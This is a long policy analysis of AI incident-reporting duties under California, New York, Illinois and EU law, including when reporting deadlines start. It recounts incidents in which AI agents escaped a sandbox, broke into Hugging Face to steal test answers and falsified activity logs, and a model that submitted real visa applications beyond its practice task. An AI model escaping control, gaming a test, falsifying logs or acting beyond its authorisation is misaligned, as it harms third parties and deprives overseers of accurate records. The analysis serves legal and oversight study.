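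Suppose a developer learns of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Friday 5 February 2027. It must report to the Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Monday, and to the office in New York's Department of Financial Services by about the same time. It has until Saturday 20 February to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. These dates can shift because the laws differ on exactly what starts the reporting period. A company that has to report in all three states will need to do most of the work over the first weekend, so California's extra twelve days will help it very little.

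The 72-hour deadline for Illinois comes from the engrossed version of the bill. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A compliance manual should quote the final text, which the Illinois General Assembly publishes as Public Act 104-0538.

In California and Illinois, the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control while it is running equipment at a chemical plant. Until someone is hurt, the loss of control is not a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the developer has no 24-hour duty to warn anyone that an explosion is likely. Any sensible developer would still call the plant and the fire service at once, but a provision about imminent danger should apply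 before anyone is hurt.

A developer that gives the 24-hour notice should also file the ordinary report. California makes the fifteen-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, which might mean that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report, but the Illinois text has no such phrase. The notice and the report usually go to different recipients, and the state's AI officials would not learn of an incident from a call to the local police.

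### The broader triggers that legislators dropped

California's first attempt at a frontier-model law, Senate Bill 1047, covered a much broader range of events. The version on LegiPlex, a database of legislation, required a developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about each "artificial intelligence safety incident" that affected a covered model. These incidents included a model acting on its own when no user had asked it to, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm. Most of these were reportable even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon.

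Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Eight members of Congress from California had written to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed it a year later with SB 53, which Newsom signed.

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 sent reports to the attorney general and defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law sends reports to the Office of Emergency Services and sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

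New York also narrowed its definition of a reportable incident. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 had nearly the same list of incidents as SB 1047 and the same 72-hour deadline. The 2026 amendments replaced that list with California's definition but kept the deadline. Illinois copied both the definition and the deadline from New York.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access.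 The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation in late August. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, ending on 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. It also had the investigators agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

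Only California's law was in force at the time. The break-in caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm. Arnold and Llerena therefore test it against each element of the deception clause and conclude that it is unclear whether the law covers the break-in.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, found the evidence of deception arguable. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may only have been using every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August findings partly resolve this because they include a falsified activity log, which is hard to explain as mere persistence. Developers use such logs to monitor their agents, so the deception element now looks considerably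 stronger than in July.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that removing an agent's filters and asking it to hack elicits this sort of behaviour. But "this behavior" in the clause refers to deceiving the developer, which a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit.

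Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that this break-in fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. It remains uncertain whether similar conduct could foreseeably cause catastrophic harm.

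The clause also does not specify the baseline for an increase in risk. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed the day before, the break-in raised the estimate, because it showed that the agents could escape from a sealed environment and attack a third party. But the break-in only revealed the danger the agents already posed, so the risk did not increase if that danger is the baseline. Settling either point would require details of the safeguards, the agents' instructions and the effort needed to stop them. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer should not need such information to decide whether to report, because the report is supposed to supply it.

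Other incidents fall more clearly outside the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and, between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's live website. Nobody was injured, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. None of the three state laws would have required Anthropic to report the incident, but it told the government anyway.

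### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings about the falsified logs, so his testimony is weaker evidence on the deception clause than it may appear. It is still the only official reading of the clause so far, and a developer with a similar incident would cite it.

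A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a fair description of the law, and the limit is sensible, because the state's AI officials would learn nothing about AI from a report that criminals had stolen passwords from an AI company's payroll department. But the statement does not fully answer the criticism, because OpenAI's own agents were the attackers in the Hugging Face case.

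Federal guidance published in October distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from what it calls "super intelligence control incidents", a distinction the spokesperson's statement leaves out. Hoefer explains that the target of a cybersecurity incident is a computer system or its information. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. A legislature could require reports of control incidents without also requiring reports of cybersecurity incidents such as payroll breaches.

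At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public cannot request the reports, so the first public evidence will be the office's annual summary in January, which will give only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. A total of zero could mean either that no reportable incidents had occurred or that developers had not reported them.

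### How wide the trigger should be

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Either loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but an event could be reportable without them. The theft of a model's weights would be reportable even if it hurt nobody.

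Supporters of a broad trigger argue that it is practical because a report with only a date, a reason and a plain description takes a company little work. They would keep narrow triggers for duties that require more work. Few events would need a report within hours, and a company could fix the problem before writing a full account. Supporters would also let a regulator adjust the list of reportable events over time, since an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine by 2028.

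In SB 53's preamble, the California legislature describes timely reporting as essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. If most incidents become reportable only after people have been killed or injured, the authorities will learn little about emerging risks from the reports, and they will probably have heard about the deaths already.

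There is still a good case for a narrow list. Developers need to know within three days whether a duty applies, and they can check whether someone was injured more easily than they can predict what would surprise an official. A standard based on surprise could also make reporting inconsistent, because one laboratory might report every odd test result while another decided that nothing its models did was unexpected. Developers facing penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure in Illinois would tend to report too much, and a small state office would have to read it all. Regulations could remove some of this uncertainty, but until they exist companies would have to guess.

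The narrow list is less clear than its defenders suggest, which weakens the case for it. Whether the Hugging Face case was reportable depended on whether agents had been deceptive and whether the risk had materially increased, and lawyers who specialise in these statutes could not answer either question with confidence. A list based on what the model did, regardless of its motives or the eventual harm, could be narrower than the LawAI proposal and clearer than the current law. It might require a report whenever an AI system, without instructions to do so, gets past its developer's controls and reaches someone else's computers. The Hugging Face break-in would have met that test on the first day.

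Wiener argues that SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, was better. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local, because the bill listed several kinds of reportable incident. He is probably right. The agents acted in ways nobody had requested and their containment failed, so the incident fits two items on the bill's list, neither of which requires proof of deception. But SB 1047 also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, which is close to the element of SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena find hardest to satisfy. An official who considered the Hugging Face break-in too minor to be reportable under SB 53 could have reached the same conclusion under SB 1047.

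Supporters of SB 1047 have a stronger argument about prevention. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it would have made companies take more measures to prevent such losses of control. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

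### Proposals since the break-in

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in they publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened, Mission Local reports. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The same month, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended that mandatory reporting include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It also recommended covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California and Illinois already ask whether a reported incident involved internal use, so their laws do not rule out such incidents, but the harm requirement excludes most of them in practice because a model that misbehaves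 inside a laboratory seldom injures anyone.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) urged California to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". The report defends SB 53 as a critical first step, arguing that officials need evidence to write good rules for such a fast-changing technology. That argument depends on officials actually receiving reports. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

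California published its own recommendations on 18 November in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives the recommendation on reporting as "Expand safety incident reporting", but does not specify which further incidents should count or how quickly developers should report them. A legislator could follow this recommendation by adding theft of model weights to the list of reportable incidents, or by requiring a report of every near miss.

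Any change will fall mainly to the next governor, Xavier Becerra. He takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

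The federal government has moved faster than the states, though without a statute. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and so compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The practices also define near misses and provide channels for sharing information about them. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly count as a control incident,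 and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too.

California could make some use of this guidance without a new law. SB 53 lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, and those rules can include guidance documents if the Office of Emergency Services designates them. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would break state law if it failed to do so. Few companies would choose a broader duty unless they wanted one procedure for both governments. This would be harder to do in Illinois, where the federal document must also require independent audits.

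If California widens its definition in 2027, the three states will no longer use the same one. A developer would then have to check each incident against at least two lists. California could require a report within fifteen days about an event that New York and Illinois, which have 72-hour deadlines, would not require it to report.

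## Deciding whether an event is reportable in the European Union and elsewhere

A frontier developer with European customers already has to check the EU AI Act as well as the American laws. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which can be far smaller than the disasters the American laws cover. A single death or unlawful discrimination by hiring software can be enough.

The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and most of its reports go to national authorities. Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, and its reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. A company that builds one of these models and sells a hiring product built on it may have both duties.

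### The four harms in the definition

Both duties depend on the same definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
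- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because AI systems mostly harm people through decisions that other people make. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls, which the Act treats as high-risk, gives a heart attack a low priority. The dispatcher follows the ranking, the ambulance arrives forty minutes late and the caller dies. The provider (the EU's word for a developer) could not avoid reporting the death by arguing that the dispatcher could have overruled the software, because the ranking still led to the death indirectly.

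The definition does not limit how long the chain of causes can be. If someone loses a job because of biased software and falls seriously ill a year later, one could argue that the software indirectly led to the illness. A provider would rarely learn of such a case, and a regulator would probably not expect a report.

Three of the four harms have to be serious. The infrastructure clause is the strictest, because the disruption must also be irreversible. A six-hour blackout in a large city is serious, but a provider could argue that it need not report it because power was restored. The fundamental-rights clause has no seriousness requirement and no minimum number of victims, so on its wording one unlawful rejection might be reportable.

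The Commission's guidance on Article 73 should settle some of these questions. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The draft (European Commission, 2025) does not cover reports about the largest general-purpose models.

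### Biased hiring software as a serious incident

The draft's examples of reportable incidents include discriminatory loan approvals, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Hiring software that marks down everyone over fifty is hard to distinguish from that example. Both are high-risk uses that affect people through a decision someone else makes, and EU law bans age discrimination in employment. So the seller whose software has the age gap would have a reportable incident in Europe if it could establish that the gap was unlawful.

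That is harder to establish than a physical injury. In the ambulance case, the man's death is clear, and only the ranking's contribution to it is uncertain. Article 73 also sets a lower threshold for deaths, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It must report other incidents once a link is reasonably likely.

The seller of the hiring software has more steps to work through. It needs results from enough applicants to show that older people score lower than younger people with the same record, and evidence that employers rejected some older applicants as a result. Then it has to decide whether the difference in treatment broke the law. EU employment law lets an employer justify some differences in treatment by age if they serve a legitimate aim in a proportionate way, and the seller may not know what aim its customers would claim.

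Article 73 relaxes the standard of proof only for the causal link. It does not specify how sure a provider must be that anyone has broken the law, so a provider reluctant to report could delay by seeking more legal advice. But in a discrimination case before a European court, a rejected applicant only has to establish facts from which the court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. A provider with figures that meet that test would struggle to explain to a regulator why it had not reported them.

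The EU duty sets a shorter deadline than Colorado's repealed law did. It is also narrower in that it requires an actual breach, whereas Colorado expressly included discrimination that was "reasonably likely" to have happened. The seller's January test, done before release, would not have started a deadline in either place.

### Deadlines and recipients under Article 73

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* sets three reporting deadlines, each counted from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a similar timetable, which METR summarises.

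| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, largest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not listed as a harm | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

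The deadlines in the table are the latest a provider may report. A provider that establishes the causal link on day three must report immediately, even if its deadline is fifteen days. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The second row could matter a great deal to the seller, because the Act defines a widespread infringement to include a breach of EU law that harms people in at least two member states other than the one where the breach took place or the provider is based. If the seller is German and its software has marked down older applicants in France and Italy, it would probably have two days to report. That is the same limit as for a collapsed power grid, even though discrimination is the slowest of these harms to confirm. A two-day limit is workable only because the first report can be incomplete. The seller could report the score gap and the number of customers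 first and send the legal analysis later.

It would send the report to the market surveillance authority of each country where the incident occurred. If the incident is a breach of fundamental-rights law, that authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. The authority has seven days from receiving any report to take appropriate measures, a deadline that Colorado's attorney general would not have had.

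The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before doing any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. So if engineers want to delete the graduation-date line and rerun the scores to see whether the gap disappears, they should first keep an untouched copy or notify the authority.

Some providers report fewer incidents under Article 73 because other EU laws already require them to report. A maker of medical devices reports a patient's injury under the medical-device rules and uses Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental-rights law, such as discrimination. Providers of listed high-risk systems also report only these breaches under Article 73 if their sector has an equivalent reporting duty.

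### What the 2026 delay changed

The agreement of May 2026 became a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the start date of Article 73 unchanged but postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which determine which systems count as high-risk and what their providers must do. Those sections now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

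Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. The reporting duty is therefore formally in force, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count it as in force in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. The better reading is that nobody owes an Article 73 report about hiring software before December 2027. A regulator could reply that the Act already lists the high-risk uses. A provider that learns of a death or a large-scale breach of rights before then would be wise to report it voluntarily, since the report would take little effort and the legal argument might fail.

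The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for older systems, which could leave much existing software outside the duty for years. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to a system already on the market before the new start date only if its design later changes significantly. So if the seller's current version is on sale in Europe before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, private employers can keep using it and the seller will not have to file Article 73 reports. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

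This gives sellers a reason to avoid thorough repairs. Deleting the line that penalises old graduation dates is probably too small a change to bring the software under the Act, but retraining the model on fairer data might be large enough. A seller that retrained its model could then acquire a reporting duty that a competitor who left the same fault unrepaired did not have.

The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery to a part of the Act where Article 73 does not apply, so an injury caused by the AI safety controls of a factory robot will fall under machinery law. It made the AI Office the recipient of reports on many systems whose provider built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, and on systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A laboratory that sells a hiring assistant based on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a payroll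 firm that built the same product on the laboratory's model would report to national authorities.

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty generally applies to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, though the AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. Developers whose models fall between the two thresholds may therefore have to report incidents in the EU but not in California, New York or Illinois.

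The article sets no number of days. A developer that hid a death for six months would plainly have delayed unduly, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a duty with no stated period has no point at which a company can breach it. But a regulator and a developer could argue indefinitely about whether a report that arrives on day twelve was unduly delayed.

The Code of Practice sets the missing numbers for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, and Meta has not. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years. The Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form's fields follow the information the Code requires.

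Because the Code is voluntary, the AI Office cannot fine a company only for missing the five-day deadline. It would have to show undue delay under Article 55. A signatory that had agreed to five days would struggle to defend a report on day twelve, while Meta, which did not sign, could more easily argue that its own schedule was reasonable.

The five-day deadline differs sharply from American law. In the earlier example of the contractor who sold stolen weights, California's law required no report until someone was injured seven months later. A signatory of the Code with a model on the European market would have to report a theft of its weights within five days, even if no one had been hurt.

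The rules also differ for ordinary accidents. If someone died after following a general-purpose chatbot's wrong answer about a safe dose of a medicine, no state law would require a report, because the developer would not have lost control of the model and one death does not count as a catastrophe. But a signatory with reason to think its model was involved would have ten days to tell the AI Office.

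Developers can mostly decide for themselves whether to report near misses. The Code defines near misses, but a developer has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event undermines its case for the model's safety. According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI Office would then be more likely to learn of the near miss from an update to the developer's safety documents than from an incident report.

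### The Hugging Face break-in under the EU rules

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, caused limited financial loss and did not, as far as anyone has reported, disrupt critical infrastructure. The remaining one of the Act's four harms, a breach of fundamental-rights law, might apply if OpenAI's agents had unlawfully accessed personal data. The Code's entry for serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, although it applies less obviously when a model attacks another company's computers than when someone steals the model. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That probably excludes the more powerful, unreleased model, but not GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the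 incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI did file a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it.

The AI Office does not appear to have ruled publicly on the question. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

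Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, including the Article 55 reporting duty. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American laws, the Act also allows fines on smaller developers.

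Its powers over high-risk systems are formally wider but will have little bearing on incident reports until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, it will be able to inspect a provider's premises, fine the provider for breaking any applicable provision, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider cooperates.

### Which duties bind in other countries

Outside the EU and the United States, very few companies have a binding duty to report an AI incident as such. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU but not China or the United States. As of 30 July 2026, they had recorded 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 confirmed cases of a missing provision, several of which can come from one country. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting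 duty of their own: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, and France and Germany, which rely on EU law.

Even the figure of 27 is generous. Nineteen of those provisions set no consequence for failing to report, and only six give a deadline in hours or days. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU that requires the company that built a model to report a serious incident. The binding rules that do exist fall on somebody else:

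| Jurisdiction | Who reports, and what | Time allowed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Courts report adverse events involving generative AI | 72 hours | Binding on the judiciary |
| India | Online platforms report material that another statute requires them to report | None stated | Binding |
| India | AI-assisted cyberattacks go to the national cyber response team | 6 hours | Guidelines that build on an existing duty |
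| South Korea | Financial companies report AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system | Immediately | Voluntary |
| Japan | Public bodies, and the companies that sell them AI, report incidents within government | No fixed period | Procurement guidelines |
| United Kingdom | An evaluation template asks developers about reporting | No fixed period | Not binding |
| Australia | Guidance asks developers to report | No fixed period | Not binding |

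South Korea comes closest to the European approach without having the reporting duty. Its AI Basic Act places binding obligations on developers of large models and, with its enforcement decree, sets a threshold of training computation. But neither creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only channel is in the financial regulator's guidelines for its licensees, so a bank might report a failing model even though the model's developer had no duty to report anything.

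Those guidelines go further than the EU's rules in one way, because a financial company should report even if it is only concerned that an incident may occur. However, they set no penalty for failing to report. A draft notice for developers above the computing threshold was out for consultation in the summer and may fill part of the gap.

India has deliberately left out penalties. Its guidelines for a national AI incident database separate reporting from punishment, and an advisory committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. This could produce more candid reports than the threat of fines would, especially about near misses, but it gives companies that prefer to stay silent no reason to report.

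Brazil may eventually impose a reporting duty on AI providers, but the bill containing it has been before the legislature for more than three years. The bill leaves the deadline to sectoral authorities, which have not yet set one.

China relies on its binding cybersecurity rules. Under reporting measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China brought into force on 1 November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. An AI company has to comply when an incident seriously damages networks, systems or data. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers could trigger a report, but hiring software that marked down older applicants would not.

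Any country that extends an older reporting regime to AI will have the same difficulty. Such a regime can start quickly because banks already know how to reach their regulator and cyber response teams already take incident reports. But the existing rules may not require a report of an AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, even if it has harmed many people. Israel has partly dealt with this by adapting the test for what must be reported. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

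Australia's rules may change soonest. When an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal this year, Australian guidance did not require developers to report AI incidents. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in November that the government was planning tougher AI rules in response to the breach. A company with Australian users should monitor those plans and check its existing duties under privacy and cybersecurity law, which apply whether or not AI caused a breach.

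The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports a similar result for a partly different group of countries. Of the 24 it assessed, using public information up to the end of August, fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Schwab and colleagues also found no institution in the twenty jurisdictions charged with comparing reports across models and providers. Each company or public body reports only on what it controls. If ten vendors built hiring products on the same faulty model, each might see a small age gap in its own applicants' results and treat it as chance. The pattern would be obvious in the combined results, but no authority would have them.

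## Fixing the date of discovery

Most AI reporting laws count their deadlines from the discovery of a problem but do not define discovery. A vendor may dismiss a small age gap as chance in April and accept in September that it was real. If the vendor has a duty to report the gap, it has to work out which date counts as the discovery. The starting date can matter more than the length of the deadline, since fifteen days from an early date may end before 72 hours from a late one.

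### Six possible starting points

Companies usually learn of a problem in steps, and a deadline could start at any of them.

| Starting point | In the hiring case | Rules that count from about here |
|---|---|---|
| The event | The first older applicant loses a job | None of the AI laws |
| First anomaly | A routine test gives odd scores | None of the AI laws expressly |
| Credible outside report | An employer complains and sends figures | Colorado 2024, if the report comes from a deployer |
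| Reasonable belief | The evidence makes discrimination probable | Colorado 2024; Illinois; the EU's duty to report immediately |
| Confirmed cause | Engineers find the line that penalises old graduation dates | None of the AI laws requires this much |
| Formal determination | Managers decide that the law requires a report | The US securities rule; possibly New York |

California and the EU's outer time limits are missing from the table because "discovering" and "aware" could each fit more than one row.

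After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter, which the office of Rep. Casar of Texas published. They asked separately when the test began, when the agent reached the internet, when it got into Hugging Face's systems, when OpenAI first learned of the incident, and when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face.

Colorado's repealed law used the word "discovers", but the developer only had to discover that its system was "reasonably likely to have caused" discrimination, even if it had not confirmed the cause.

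California's law gives the least guidance on when discovery occurs. A frontier developer has fifteen days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", and an alert that nobody has understood is probably not a discovery. Once engineers know what the model did, the period could start immediately, or only when someone concludes that those facts amount to a critical safety incident. Starting it immediately is better, because otherwise a company could extend its deadline by delaying legal review. But that rule is harsh in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where specialists could not tell whether the definition applied.

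Illinois avoids part of this problem by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The developer must know the facts, but a court can decide whether those facts justified the belief, so the company could not defend a late report by saying that nobody there had concluded an incident had occurred.

The start of New York's reporting deadline needs to be checked against the amended statute. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted from when a developer learned of an incident or learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the final agreement that December, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report after "determining that an incident occurred". A company can choose when to make that determination, and may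 do so weeks after it had reason to believe an incident had occurred. A developer in doubt should count from the earlier date.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, while the fixed deadlines run from when the provider becomes "aware of the serious incident". These starting points are hard to separate because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm.

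Suppose the provider of software that ranks emergency calls hears on 1 June that a caller has died, and learns on 8 June that the dispatcher had followed the software's ranking. The ten-day limit ends on 11 June if awareness means knowing of the death, and on 18 June if it means knowing that the software helped to cause it. The first reading fits the Act better, since the provider already has to report a death as soon as it suspects a link, and a limit that began only then would add little. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models avoids this ambiguity by counting from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

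Article 73 also refers to the deployer's awareness "where applicable". This probably covers only a deployer that has to report for itself because it cannot reach the provider. If it covered every deployer, the provider's deadline could expire before anyone had told the provider about the incident.

### Whose knowledge counts

The AI laws do not specify who within a company has to know. In the United States, courts would probably apply the general law of agency, under which a company usually knows what its employees learn in doing their jobs. If an engineer whose job is to test the hiring software finds the age gap, the company has probably discovered it, even if the engineer tells nobody. It is less clear whether the company has discovered the gap if a salesperson hears a rumour about it at a conference.

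Employees may know of an incident well before their company acknowledges it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks about a swarm of the company's agents targeting a German wiki site. They said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If a reporting law had covered the incident, the deadline could have started when those employees found out, provided monitoring the agents was part of their job.

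The date of discovery is less certain when a contractor finds the problem. Under European data-protection guidance, a company counts as aware of a breach at a contractor that handles its data only once the contractor tells it. US health-privacy rules instead treat a hospital as knowing what its agents know. None of the AI laws specifies which approach applies. A developer that hires an outside firm to test its model should therefore require the firm, by contract, to pass on serious findings within a day or so. Otherwise the developer's deadline may start before the firm reports the finding.

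Automated monitors raise a different problem, because an alert can go unread for days. CyberScoop reports that in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool flagged the activity of OpenAI's agents on 27 June 2026, but the run continued until a service failed on 4 July. If an engineer read the alert on 27 June and let the run continue, OpenAI knew of the activity that day, but if nobody read it, OpenAI only had the means of knowing. A law that counts from actual discovery would set a later deadline in the second case, although the danger was the same.

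### When a company should have known

The law treats a company as having constructive knowledge of anything it would have discovered with reasonable care. Actual knowledge can come months later, even when nobody is hiding anything. In November 2025, an incorrect setting during a technical migration caused OpenAI to lose some of the audit logs it keeps for business customers. It found out the following February, when customers complained, because a second fault had disrupted its monitoring and it had no alert for a fall in the number of logs. No AI law would cover this ordinary software fault, but it illustrates the difference. OpenAI had actual knowledge in February, and it would have had constructive knowledge in November if a reasonably careful company would have had such an alert.

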